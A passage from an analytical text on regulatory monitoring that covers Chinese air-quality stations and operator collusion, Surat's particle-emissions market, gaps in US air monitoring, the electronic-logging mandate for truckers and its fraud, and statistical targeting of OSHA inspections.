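Axbard and Deng compared similar cities on either side of the population and area thresholds that determined how many monitors a city got. Each additional monitor raised enforcement by about 20% and cut satellite-measured pollution across the whole city by about 3%. The median city got three monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that the published version of the study put the programme's overall effect at 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms per cubic metre of PM2.5, the finest and most harmful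 of the particles that regulators usually track. The monitors in these cities recorded about 45 on average, so the improvement was real but only 1 or 2%.

The monitors seem to have worked only where mayors still had a chance of promotion. Axbard and Deng found little evidence that the monitors made the public in these smaller cities more aware of pollution, so pressure from residents probably wasn't the cause. Mayors enforced the rules because their superiors could now see the air quality and would consider it when deciding on promotions.

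### Monitors with no penalty attached

An experiment in Surat, a textile city in the Indian state of Gujarat, tested the effect of continuous monitoring when nobody's money depended on the readings. The state's pollution board had long relied on outside auditors, and researchers found that the auditors colluded with the factories they were supposed to report on. Sudarshan (2023) explains in *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India* that even an honest test was slow, because engineers had to draw a sample from the chimney, take it to a laboratory, dry the particles and weigh them. The result showed only how the plant behaved on the day of the test.

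A continuous emissions monitor stays in the chimney. One type shines a laser through the smoke and measures how much light the particles block, while another detects the electric charge that passing particles induce in a probe. Neither measures the particles' mass directly, so engineers first have to calibrate the device. They typically take nine manual samples with the boiler running at different levels and fit a straight line, y = a + bx, where x is the device's electrical signal and y is the concentration of particles. If a is 10 and b is 20, a signal of 7 means 150 milligrams per cubic metre, the usual legal limit. Anyone who could get b recorded as 15 would make the same smoke read as 115, so a regulator has to check the calibration as well as the emissions.

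Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, worked with the board to randomise the order in which about 350 plants joined the scheme. The plants paid for the devices. From spring 2018 the board followed a ladder of responses for plants that were among the week's five worst and had exceeded the limit:

1. after one week, an automatic text message and email;
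2. after two weeks in a row, a letter;
3. after three, a meeting;
4. after four, a site visit, at which officials took a manual sample.

Indian law did not accept the monitor's readings as grounds for a penalty, so only the manual sample could lead to punishment. A plant that ranked among the worst five for three weeks and sixth worst in the fourth could avoid the visit.

The researchers found no difference in emissions between the plants that reported to the board and the others. They suggested that the comparison plants, which were also installing devices, might have changed their behaviour too, making any effect harder to detect. Their other explanation was that plants ignored the monitors because bad readings had few consequences. The second seems more likely, given what happened in Surat when the board attached a price to the readings.

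The same gap exists across India. Since 2014 the national regulator has required large plants in 17 industries to install these monitors. It can use the readings to decide where to send inspectors, but not to penalise anyone. CEEW, an Indian research institute on energy and the environment, measured how much of the data arrived. In 2020 average availability ranged from 10% in Assam to 67% in Meghalaya, and was 36% at refineries. Fewer than 7% of the gaps in the data lasted more than 72 hours, the point at which the authorities may order a plant to stop, but those long gaps made up more than 92% of the missing hours.

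### A price for every kilogram

In 2019 the Gujarat board started a market in permits to emit particles. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues randomly assigned 162 of 318 coal-burning plants to the market and left the other 156 under the old rules (*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, 2025). All 318 had to install monitors. Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram. The board gave out 80% of the permits free and auctioned the rest, and plants could trade them. At the end of each four-to-six-week period, a plant in the market had to hold enough permits to cover the emissions its monitor had recorded.

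A plant paid a fine of 200 rupees for each kilogram of emissions its permits didn't cover, twice the maximum permit price. The board took the fine from the plant's advance deposit, usually 200,000 rupees. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kg with permits for 1,456. Its fine for the 3,260 kg shortfall was 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost. The plant had also failed to pay its deposit, so the board closed it for two weeks until it paid. Nobody had to negotiate the size of a fine, because anyone could calculate it from the reading.

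The plants in the market emitted 20 to 30% less than the others. They held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% had met the old concentration limit before the trial. Those two rates measure compliance with different rules, and a plant in the market can comply by buying permits, so the fall in emissions is the better test. The researchers also estimated that the market made it 11% cheaper to cut a given amount of pollution, and that its health benefits were worth at least 25 times its costs.

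The trial can't separate the effects of trading, the certainty of fines and a tighter limit. The board first limited total emissions to 280 tons a month, then lowered the limit in steps to 170 after the monitors showed that it was too generous. This was an adaptive standard, as defined earlier, with officials making the adjustments. Part of the fall in emissions came from the lower limit and might have happened under any system that enforced it.

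Plants in the market also had a reason to switch off their monitors on days when they polluted heavily. The board discouraged this by filling gaps in the data with a high estimate, which rose as more data went missing, so gaps cost plants money. The researchers used more neutral estimates in their analysis. They also calculated that plants in the market would have had to pollute at a much higher rate than the others during the gaps to shrink the effect by much, so hidden emissions probably don't explain the result.

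The harsh estimates also affected plants that had done nothing wrong. When the market reopened after the Covid-19 lockdown, many plants were still shut and sent no data, so the system counted smoke they had not produced against them. They petitioned the board, which gave them extra permits. Without these, 37 plants would have been in breach.

Industry produces about a third of the fine particles in Surat's air. If every plant in the city cut its emissions by a quarter, and industry's contribution to the particles fell in proportion, total fine-particle pollution would fall by about 8%. That is much more than the reduction from the Chinese monitors, but still small in a city where fine-particle pollution is 10 to 20 times the World Health Organization's guideline.

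### Hiring the firm that runs the monitor

The Surat devices measure emissions from a particular chimney, while China's stations measure the air of a whole city, so the city government is the natural suspect for tampering. At first the cities' own environmental bureaus ran the automatic stations, and some bureaus sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, sometimes removing it when the readings became suspiciously low and putting it back when pollution rose again.

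In 2016 the environment ministry took control of the stations from the cities. It hired six private companies to run nearly 1,500 of them, assigned each company cities in several provinces, and covered the costs itself so that no city would pay for its own monitoring. Axbard and Deng found that the stations' readings then matched the satellite data more closely, and that each additional monitor had a larger effect on enforcement and pollution. They treat this evidence as suggestive, since other things may have changed at the same time.

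But the companies also sold services to local governments, such as running additional monitors in industrial zones. Fisman and colleagues examined 431 of these contracts between 2015 and 2018. After the reform, the probability that a city gave a contract in a given quarter to the company running its national stations rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five companies, from a starting point of 12.5%. The effect appeared only in cities whose party secretary, the top local official, was 57 or younger at the time of the 2018 National People's Congress and could still expect promotion.

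After a city signed such a contract, the pollution its stations reported fell by 3.3 to 5%, depending on the measure, but satellite readings for the same places did not change. Enforcement also fell against firms within 15 km of a station, while it rose against firms 30 to 45 km away, which tend to be smaller and less polluting. The researchers interpret this to mean that the companies rewarded their new customers with lower pollution readings, which gave officials less reason to act against the big factories nearby.

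Among cities that were more polluted to begin with, PM2.5 improved by 0.56 micrograms less in those with contracts than in the others. The paper divides this by the gain of 0.42 to 0.86 that Axbard and Deng attributed to the monitoring programme, and estimates that collusion undid 65 to 130% of the benefit in those cities. This is the paper's weakest number because it is one uncertain estimate divided by another.

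Lin Yang, who discussed the paper at a 2026 conference, questioned the satellite comparison because it averages pollution over a radius of 10 km (Yang 2026). Suppose a city moved its dirty activity from within 3 km of a station to somewhere 8 km away. The air at the station would really improve but the satellite average would stay the same, which would look exactly like tampering. The satellite data may also be too noisy to pick up small changes. In Fisman and colleagues' data, satellite and station readings are only loosely related, so a real fall of 4% might hardly show up in the satellite data.

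The contracts could also have an innocent explanation. A city may find it cheaper and easier to deal with a company that already has staff there. Yang also wondered why a company would risk losing its national contract, and possibly its business, for a fairly small local one.

Convenience could explain why the contracts went to those companies, but it doesn't easily explain why the effect stopped at the age when officials lose hope of promotion, or why reported pollution fell just after the signing. Some kind of gaming therefore seems likely, but it is less clear that the companies falsified the data. The cities may instead have moved the pollution away from the stations, which would have given people nearby cleaner air and people a few kilometres away dirtier air.

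Operators' staff have taken part in tampering. In a 2018 case in Linfen, Shanxi province, the station operator was one of the six companies. Yang describes people blocking the air inlets, spraying water on the sensors, aiming electric fans at the sampling ports, and turning the equipment off and on at night, which lowered the readings by 30 to 50%. Police detained 16 people, including environmental officials and the operator's staff. A court sentenced Zhang Wenqing, the former head of the local environment bureau, to two years in prison, and several defendants were convicted of sabotaging computer information systems. The operator lost its qualification to run stations and went on an industry blacklist.

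Yang argues that the reform helped even if the paper is right, because a city bureau could previously falsify its readings at no cost but afterwards had to award real contracts to do so. That seems fair, but it means the reform made cheating more expensive without giving city leaders less reason to cheat.

### Cleaning up only what the sensor can see

Officials can also meet monitoring targets honestly while neglecting pollution that the monitors don't detect. In 2003 China's central government began judging local officials on the readings from several hundred river monitoring stations, which detect pollution from factories upstream but not downstream. *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, a University of Chicago summary of research by Shaoda Wang, Guojun He and their colleagues, reports that factories just upstream of a station emitted 57% less pollution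 than those just downstream. The upstream factories were also 24% less productive, mainly because they had to spend more on equipment to clean their waste.

The effect extended only a few kilometres upstream, since pollution from farther away dilutes before it reaches the station. The reading was a proxy for the quality of the whole river, but officials concentrated on the stretch that affected it. This also wasted money. Cutting pollution usually gets more expensive the more a factory has already cut, so spreading smaller cuts across all the factories would have been cheaper. The researchers found that the gap in productivity was larger where officials had stronger career incentives and where the readings were harder to falsify. Secure data therefore did not prevent gaming, because officials who could not change the readings put more pressure on the factories that affected them.

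### Clean air on the days that count

Evidence from the United States suggests that polluters emit more when they know the air isn't being measured. Under the federal Clean Air Act, many stations measured fine particles only one day in six, on a calendar published by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data and found that the air was significantly worse on the other five days. The average gap was only 1.6%, according to a summary of the study in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). But it was over 7% in counties close to breaching the federal standard, and almost zero in counties with clean air. When an agency permanently shut down a station, the pattern there stopped. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests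 that local governments, as well as factories, were responding to the schedule.

The inspector general's staff did a similar analysis for 2014 to 2020. Pollution near stations that measured one day in three was about 9% higher on the days they didn't measure. The staff reached no clear result for stations that measured one day in six. Continuous or daily measurement has no scheduled days off, and by 2023 about 80% of the stations measured daily. But pollution near daily stations was also about 4% higher when they were out of service.

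The inspector general found no proof of wrongdoing at any particular station, and daily monitors may fail on days with bad air for innocent reasons. The EPA's air office replied that its analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share them, so the objection is hard to assess.

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether local governments deliberately shut down air-quality monitors. These governments issue air-quality alerts based on their own forecasts, so they know in advance which days are likely to be bad. If a monitor tends to be off on alert days, chance is a poor explanation. The study started with a monitor in Jersey City that people suspected officials had switched off during the 2013 traffic jam behind "Bridgegate", a political scandal over closed bridge lanes. That monitor took 33% fewer samples on alert days. The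 researchers then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters that behaved similarly.

Federal rules make this easy, because a station generally needs only 75% of its scheduled readings for its data to count. Suppose that in a 90-day quarter, PM2.5 averages 9 micrograms per cubic meter on 68 days and 20 on the other 22. A station that missed exactly those 22 days would still have enough data and would report 9, the current annual limit. The true average would be 11.7. No real agency could time its repairs that precisely, but if it were close to the limit, missing only some of the bad days could be enough.

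Continuous data can even help polluters avoid detection in a way that unannounced inspections do not. In 2017 Texas gave a company readings from a nearby state monitor every five minutes. According to a news report cited by the inspector general, the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would pick up less. Oklahoma gave the company similar access but withdrew it after receiving an allegation of this kind.

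### What would make the readings worth trusting

The simplest safeguard is to have someone with no stake in the result run the monitor. Paying the operator centrally helps, but China's experience suggests that the operator also shouldn't be allowed to earn money from the government it monitors. Fisman and colleagues know of no public explanation for why Beijing didn't forbid this. They suspect that a ban might have discouraged companies from bidding for the stations, forcing the ministry to pay more.

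An independent check can be much cruder than the monitor and still be useful. Satellite data are too coarse to prove wrongdoing and, as Yang's objections show, easy to misread, but an agency can use them to decide which stations to visit. The EPA needs that help. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, EPA staff examined about 20 data points, although the agency would submit some 446,000 for fine particles alone over the three years an audit covers. In December 2024 the EPA stopped publishing the schedule for intermittent monitors. This hides the schedule from factories, but local agencies still have it and can use it to avoid measuring on a bad day. The EPA's agreement to screen stations against other measurements, which its air office promised for January 2026, is therefore more important.

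Regulators could also penalize missing data, as Gujarat's board did. The EPA already lets some stations with too many gaps fill them with the highest values they have recorded. If it required this for every unexplained gap, an agency would gain nothing by switching off a monitor on a dirty day. Agencies whose monitors really did break down would then need an appeals process like the one that helped the closed plants in Surat.

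The hardest part of designing a monitoring system is deciding what should follow a bad reading. Surat's first trial and the Chinese mayors with no prospect of promotion both suggest that monitors change little when bad readings have no consequences. But higher stakes also make cheating more attractive, especially when everything depends on one threshold. A regional council estimated in 2017 that failing the federal air standards could cost San Antonio as much as $36 billion, which gives a city just under the limit a strong reason to leave out a few high readings. In Surat, a plant paid the price of one more permit for each extra kilogram it emitted, whether it was the first or the thousandth, so it gained little by hiding any single reading.

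## What did electronic logs in trucks achieve?

In Surat, emissions fell once plants had to pay for each bad reading. American trucking had penalties for decades but lacked reliable readings. Federal rules have limited the hours of interstate truck drivers since 1937, but for most of that time the main evidence of compliance was a paper log that drivers filled in themselves. In December 2017 the government began requiring an electronic log connected to the engine. Drivers broke the hours rules much less often afterwards, but researchers have found little sign that the devices prevented crashes, which is the purpose of the rules.

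### Fourteen hours on the clock

After ten hours off duty, a driver carrying freight may drive for up to 11 hours, and has to finish driving within 14 hours of starting work. There is also a weekly limit on working time. With some exceptions, the 14 hours keep running while the driver eats lunch or waits for a warehouse to load the trailer. A driver who starts at 6 a.m. has to stop driving by 8 p.m., even if he spent four hours parked at a loading dock.

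A driver with a paper log could record a false start time. Truckers, their employers and their customers have got around the legal limits on driving hours whenever money was at stake, according to Levinson's *'Data Driven' Review*. Freight prices offer some evidence of how common this was. The University of Arkansas' *Has the ELD Mandate Affected Trucking Prices* describes research showing that, before December 2017, carriers (trucking companies, including drivers who work for themselves) drove more when prices for one-off loads were high and less when they were low. Electronic logs curtailed this pattern. The legal limit did not change with freight prices, so some of the extra driving was probably illegal.

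### What the device records

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, first issued a rule on electronic recorders in 2010. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2011, and Congress ordered a new one in 2012. The new rule took effect on 18 December 2017, with strict enforcement from 1 April 2018. It exempts trucks from before 2000.

The driver logs in to the electronic logging device, or ELD, which reads the engine's computer and starts counting driving time when the truck moves. It records the date, time, approximate location, mileage and engine hours. The driver must enter whether he spent a stop working, resting or asleep. He can correct mistakes with a note, but the rules don't let him shorten driving time that the device recorded automatically.

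The monitoring is continuous, but the government sees only samples of the data. An inspector who stops a truck sees the past week's log when the driver sends the file, and FMCSA can ask for more when it audits a company. The employer can look at any time. In Yeung's scheme, this system enforces a fixed standard by checking past data, and a person decides on the penalty.

In 2015 the Department of Transportation estimated that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. It reasoned that drivers who could not hide their hours would be less tired and crash less. Crashes involving large trucks were killing more than 4,000 people a year, so the predicted cut in deaths was well under 1%. National totals change by more than that from year to year, which makes the forecast almost impossible to confirm. The predicted benefit is also small enough that a slight increase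 in some other danger would cancel it.

### Fewer violations, faster driving

The main evaluation, *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021), used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed recorders years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The study used eight of these as a control group and compared them with smaller carriers, most of which had waited until the law required the devices.

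This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the affected group. If bad weather or a busy year affects all carriers alike, the subtraction removes the effect. The method fails if something other than the mandate affected small carriers more than large ones in the same months.

Compliance improved quickly. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional violation, such as a false log or too many hours at the wheel, in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators, who typically run a single truck. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' own summary in MHL News, reports that this share fell to 8.0% in the first months and to 6.0% under strict enforcement. According to the University of Arkansas, the published estimate was a 43% drop in hours violations among single-truck carriers. These carriers still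 broke the rules more often than the control group. The researchers suspect that some drivers took the risk because they still thought an inspection was unlikely.

Unsafe driving, by contrast, increased. Inspectors recorded an average of 248 violations a week by owner-operators for things like speeding, following too closely and changing lanes improperly in the first eight months of 2017, and 356 a week in the same months of 2018. The table shows how unsafe driving violations and crashes changed between the two years, by size of carrier.

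| Carrier | Unsafe-driving violations | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | Up 43.4% | Up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | Up 18.6% | Up by a similar amount |
| Large carriers with their own trucks | Up 6.5% | Slightly down, but not by a statistically significant amount |

The difference between the owner-operators' 43.4% and the large carriers' 6.5% is about 37 percentage points. The published estimate for single-truck carriers was lower, at 26%, but that is still a large change in under a year.

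Violations are only a proxy for dangerous driving because an officer has to see them, so if the police stopped more small trucks, they would record more violations even if nobody drove worse. But a general increase in stops should also have pushed up the figure for large carriers, which rose by only 6.5%. More stops could explain the gap only if the police had focused on small carriers in particular, and the weekly counts alone can't rule that out.

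### Did crashes go up?

Trade papers most often cite the 11.6% rise in crashes among owner-operators. *ELD Mandate* (Lockridge, 2022) reports a 9% rise for carriers with two to 20 trucks. The 11.6% comes from comparing weekly crash counts in 2017 and 2018, without adjusting for how much freight small carriers moved each year. If they drove 10% more miles in 2018, the extra driving could explain most of the increase.

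Scott and his colleagues tried to account for this using an index of national freight shipments and records of newly registered carriers, but neither measures how many miles the small carriers drove. The study's formal conclusion is therefore more cautious than the headlines: small firms' crashes "did not fall relative to large firms, and may have increased". The evidence that unsafe driving increased is considerably stronger than the evidence that crashes did.

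Critics of the study said it should have counted only crashes caused by fatigue, since those are what the mandate was meant to prevent. Balthrop replied that such crashes are hard to identify, and that the devices change drivers' incentives in other ways too. He is right to count all crashes. If the devices prevented ten crashes by tired drivers and caused ten by hurried ones, counting only fatigue crashes would make the mandate look like a success, although the roads were no safer.

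The study's other weakness is that its data stop five months after strict enforcement began. Since then, drivers may have learned to plan their days better, or carriers may have found customers who load trucks faster. National figures don't show whether the mandate made roads safer. Crashes, injuries and deaths rose after it took effect, but Overdrive's *ELDs and highway safety* reports that Robin Hutcheson, then head of FMCSA, did not think any one factor could explain a rise or a fall. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* found that the government could not confirm that the mandate had improved safety.

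### The earlier study that found a benefit

In a 2014 study for FMCSA, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found that trucks with electronic recorders had about 12% fewer crashes per mile than trucks without them. That is a much larger reduction than the official forecast for the whole industry.

The two studies covered different carriers. The Virginia Tech study covered the years before the mandate, when carriers chose whether to buy recorders. A carrier that chose to record its drivers' hours honestly probably also trained them better, maintained its trucks and dismissed reckless drivers. The mandate put the same device in the trucks of carriers that had chosen not to buy it.

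In the earlier results, crashes that the truck driver could have prevented were only about 5% lower with recorders, so crashes the driver could not have prevented must have been lower by more. If recorders work by keeping drivers rested, they should mainly reduce preventable crashes. The pattern looks more like a difference between the fleets, perhaps in their routes or working hours, than an effect of the recorders.

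Carriers in both studies did not adopt the device at random, unlike the plants in Surat, which were assigned to the permit market by chance. FMCSA could have phased in the mandate by lottery, which would have given a much clearer answer at little extra cost.

### Miles against the clock

Most long-distance drivers earn money by the mile or by the load, and many earn little or nothing for waiting. Suppose a driver gets 60 cents a mile and averages 60 miles an hour. If he drives for the full 11 hours, he covers 660 miles and earns $396. If a warehouse keeps him waiting for five hours, only nine of his 14 hours are left, enough for 540 miles, and he earns $72 less.

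A driver who had been kept waiting could record a shorter wait in a paper log and still drive the full 11 hours. The electronic device prevents that, but he can drive faster. To cover 660 miles in nine hours he would have to average 73 miles an hour. Few could manage that, but every extra mile an hour over those nine hours earns him $5.40, and only the chance of a ticket limits him. In FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, Scott said the mandate had cut productivity, so drivers "had to try to work faster". Balthrop described a dashboard screen showing a driver that he has 20 minutes left, which will put him in a hurry if he hasn't found somewhere to park.

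The researchers call this offence displacement, a term from criminology for what happens when closer policing of one crime pushes people into another. The displacement is particularly harmful if speeding is the more dangerous offence, and the University of Arkansas cites research that finds a much stronger link to fatal truck crashes for unsafe driving than for fatigue. Displacement may also explain why small carriers reacted most. A large company can leave an empty trailer at a customer's warehouse and pick up a full one, so its drivers seldom wait, whereas an owner-operator with one trailer has to stay while the warehouse fills it.

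One remedy would be to control speed as well. FMCSA and the federal road safety agency proposed devices to cap the speed of heavy vehicles but withdrew the proposal because, according to FMCSA's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026), trucks that are slower than surrounding traffic are a hazard. Balthrop had also warned that capped trucks could frustrate the drivers stuck behind them. Another remedy would be to reduce the pressure to hurry. Scott and his colleagues suggested more flexible hours rules for drivers whom customers keep waiting, and paying drivers for the wait would probably help too. If a warehouse owed the driver in the example $72 for the five hours, he would have much less reason to speed.

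### The employer's view of the cab

Karen Levy, a professor of information science at Cornell University, studied truckers for her book *Data Driven* (2022). She told Truckers News (*New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*) that drivers took the mandate as a sign that the government did not trust them to tell the truth or to know the right thing to do. Many told her that the industry's real problems were long waits at warehouses, low pay and high turnover, none of which the device addresses.

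Drivers had used the looseness of paper logs to break the law, but also to judge for themselves when to rest. A tired driver could sleep for two hours in the afternoon and finish the trip in the evening, when he was alert. With electronic logs, the nap counted against his time limit, so he had a reason to drive tired under a rule meant to prevent it. A fixed limit cannot account for how a driver feels, and strict enforcement removes the discretion that had made the limit tolerable.

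The mandate also gave employers more power, although the law was about drivers' hours. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* calls it the "backbone for corporate surveillance" and compares it to a law requiring everyone to carry a telephone. Hardly anybody sells a phone that only makes calls, so such a law would in effect require people to carry a camera and a location tracker. Similarly, carriers that have to buy a logging device can get one with other kinds of tracking.

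Dispatchers used to depend on drivers to tell them where the truck was and how many driving hours were left. Now a dispatcher can look this up and ask why a driver with three hours left has parked. FMCSA knew this could lead to harassment. After the 2011 court decision it added measures against it, and its rules forbid carriers to use the device's data to push drivers into breaking the limits or driving while too tired. But a driver who refuses a dispatcher has to convince somebody that he was tired, and the device shows that he had time left but doesn't measure fatigue.

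The safety rule is not responsible for all of this. Large carriers had installed recorders voluntarily and would presumably have kept adding features without a mandate. The law mainly affected small companies, and drivers who had chosen them partly to avoid being watched. For owner-operators, who have no boss, the new surveillance comes from the state and perhaps from customers who want to track their freight. App-based companies have taken this kind of control over drivers much further.

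### Drivers who did not exist

In December 2022 a Triton Logistics truck ran into the back of a slow-moving party bus on a Virginia interstate, killing three passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents, concluded that the truck driver was fatigued from driving too long and sleeping too little. It also found that Triton had created accounts for nonexistent drivers in its logging system.

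This works because two people often share a long-distance truck, one sleeping while the other drives. When the real driver has used up his 11 hours, he can log in as the imaginary partner and carry on. The device still records the truck's movements correctly, but it doesn't detect who is driving.

Other methods need the seller's help. Some devices let the provider alter the data while an inspection is going on, at the request of the driver or the company, according to an official of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of roadside inspectors, whom Transport Topics (2026) quoted. In November 2026 FMCSA took 133 devices off its approved list at once, a record. Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, reported the agency's allegations against the providers:

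- Some let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time and invent rest periods while the truck was on the road.
- Others uploaded false logs during roadside inspections.
- Some produced logs with trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, which made the driving time look shorter.

If a log showed four hours for a 520-mile trip that took eight, it would imply a speed of 130 miles an hour. A very simple program could spot that, but somebody has to run it on the logs, and the government doesn't have most of them.

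These frauds were easy to sell because manufacturers certify their own devices. The carrier chooses and pays the provider, so a provider can attract customers by offering to erase hours. China had a similar problem when the companies running its air monitors also worked for the cities whose air they measured.

The frauds also cast some doubt on the improvement in compliance. A falsified log that fools an inspector counts as a clean inspection, so part of the fall in violations may come from drivers hiding them better, though how much is unknown. Real compliance more likely explains most of the fall, which came soon after the mandate, and the market for devices that allow cheating may have been much smaller in 2018.

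### Cleaning up the list

On 1 December 2025 FMCSA announced a tougher process for vetting devices, according to *FMCSA Set to Strengthen ELD Certification Process*, a briefing by the law firm Amundsen Davis. The agency reviews each application and checks for fraud, then approves it, asks for more information, investigates further or refuses it. But manufacturers still certify that their devices meet the technical rules. A commentator in Heavy Duty Trucking called the agency's role "procedural rather than technical" and warned carriers to stay cautious, since the United States was not adopting Canada's certification system.

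Removals sped up as well. The agency revoked 79 devices between January 2025 and 20 May 2026, according to CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026). It revoked ten more in July, five in August and 121 in November, and providers withdrew another 12 themselves that month. Carriers have 60 days to replace a revoked device, after which inspectors can order the driver off the road. The burden therefore falls partly on small companies that bought a device from the government's list in good faith. The agency put one of the devices removed in November back on the list about a week later, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list* (2026).

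Revoking a device's registration may not remove its software from use either. Researchers at a freight industry association think dozens of registered devices may run on the same few software platforms (Wilkens, 2026, *Uncovering the ELD Software Security Gaps*). If so, a carrier can replace a banned device with essentially the same product under another name.

The American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents trucking companies, wants independent bodies to certify devices and keep reviewing them afterwards (FleetOwner, *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*, 2026). The ATA has a commercial interest in this because its honest members lose business to carriers that cheat, but the proposal is sensible. A single test before sale would not be enough, because a provider can change the software afterwards. A bill in Congress, the GHOSTRUCK Act, also targets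 device fraud. FMCSA has been considering changes to its device rules since 2022 and put a proposed rule on its 2026 agenda, but in November manufacturers were still certifying their own products. In February, an association of truckers and small carriers instead asked the agency to let them return to paper logs.

Carriers that tamper with their electronic logs do seem to crash more often. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) reports a CVSA comparison in which carriers that inspectors had cited for tampering in May 2026 had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than other carriers. CVSA described this as an association. A company that falsifies its logs may also neglect its brakes, which honest logs would not fix. The figure is therefore a good reason to inspect such companies, but it doesn't reliably show how many crashes honest logs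 would prevent.

Independent certification could end the support lines that erase driving time. It would do little about Triton's method, which works even on a device that works properly. An inspector can usually catch that method by checking whether the second driver is in the cab, but inspectors stop only a small share of trucks, so it matters a lot which ones they choose.

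## Do algorithms choose whom to inspect better than officials do?

Like the truck inspectors, most regulators can check only a small fraction of the people and firms they are responsible for. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and state agencies regulate safety at about 8 million workplaces. Together they have the staff to visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Risk targeting, or choosing by statistical score, is one way to decide which to inspect.

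The results vary a lot from field to field. In simulations, using scores to choose which workplaces to inspect would have prevented about twice as many injuries as OSHA's existing method. For restaurants the gains were smaller, and inspectors often ignored the algorithm's lists. A score for English hospitals was little better than guesswork. In Senegal, tax inspectors found more evasion among firms they had picked themselves than among firms an algorithm had picked.

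### From old inspections to a ranked list

An agency starts with its records of past inspections. Each record pairs what the agency knew before the visit, such as the type of business and its earlier violations, with what the inspector found. A program fits a formula to these records, and the agency uses it to score every place it could inspect next. A restaurant might score 0.23, meaning an estimated 23% chance of a serious violation. Inspectors then visit places in order of score, highest first, until they run out of time.

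An algorithm can choose badly because the agency has inspection results only for places it visited. Suppose a city has 1,000 bakeries and 1,000 takeaways, and that 300 of the bakeries and 200 of the takeaways are breaking hygiene rules. Last year inspectors went to 200 ordinary takeaways and caught 40 (20%). They also went to 50 bakeries, all inside well-run supermarkets that were easy to reach, and caught two (4%). A model trained on these results, using only the type of business, will rate takeaways as five times riskier, although bakeries break the rules more often.

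This year all 250 visits go to takeaways. Inspectors catch about 50 offenders, exactly the 20% that the model predicted, so the model looks accurate. The same number of visits to randomly chosen bakeries would have caught about 75, but nobody finds out because inspectors don't visit any bakeries. If the model had instead overestimated offending at bakeries, the mistake would not have lasted as long, because inspectors would have gone there, found few offenders and corrected the estimate.

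More detailed data would not solve this selective-data problem. A model that separated supermarket bakeries from others would still have no inspection results for the others. Reserving some visits for places chosen at random helps. Fifty visits to random bakeries would have turned up about 15 offenders and exposed the error within a year.

### Workplaces that reported their injuries anyway

OSHA's data largely avoid the problem, because employers had to report injuries whether or not an inspector came. From 1996 to 2011 the agency surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries. Its Site-Specific Targeting programme used the answers to make two lists each year, one of the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates two years earlier and one of about 7,000 with the next highest. Local offices often could not visit every workplace on a list, so software randomly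 chose as many as each office had time for.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used that lottery to measure the effect of an inspection, comparing workplaces that the software had drawn with others on the same lists. An inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep somebody off work) over five years, a fall of 9%. The raw difference between the two groups was only about 4%, because some of the drawn workplaces were never inspected and some of the others were inspected in a later year.

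The researchers then estimated what OSHA would have achieved by making the same number of visits to different workplaces. One machine learning model predicted how many injuries a workplace would have without an inspection. Another predicted how many injuries an inspection would prevent, by comparing similar workplaces with and without one. A slaughterhouse with a very bad injury record and managers who ignore inspectors would rank high on the first measure and low on the second.

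| How OSHA would choose workplaces | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Lottery among those with high injury rates two years earlier (the actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by the model | 2.1 |
| Largest reduction predicted by the model | 2.2 |

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, reports an estimated reduction of up to 16,000 injured workers over the decade studied. But most of that reduction came from a rule that needs no machine learning. Conversable Economist points out that injury rates vary from year to year, so a single bad year can put a fairly safe firm on the inspection list.

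A workplace with 50 full-time workers and the average American injury rate, 2.3 per 100 workers, would average about one injury a year. If injuries are independent, it has roughly a 3% chance of four or more in one year, which would have put it on the 2008 list, but only about a 0.003% chance of averaging that many over four years. Ranking by the number of injuries also directs inspectors towards large workplaces, where one visit can protect more people. Those visits probably take longer, though, so OSHA might have needed more staff to achieve the full gain.

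These figures describe what OSHA could have done, and a model can look good on data its makers have already seen. To check for this, Johnson and colleagues trained their models on data from 2001 to 2006, tested them on data from 2007 to 2010, and found similar benefits. The models also accurately predicted injuries at workplaces that had no inspection, which would be impossible to check in the bakery example.

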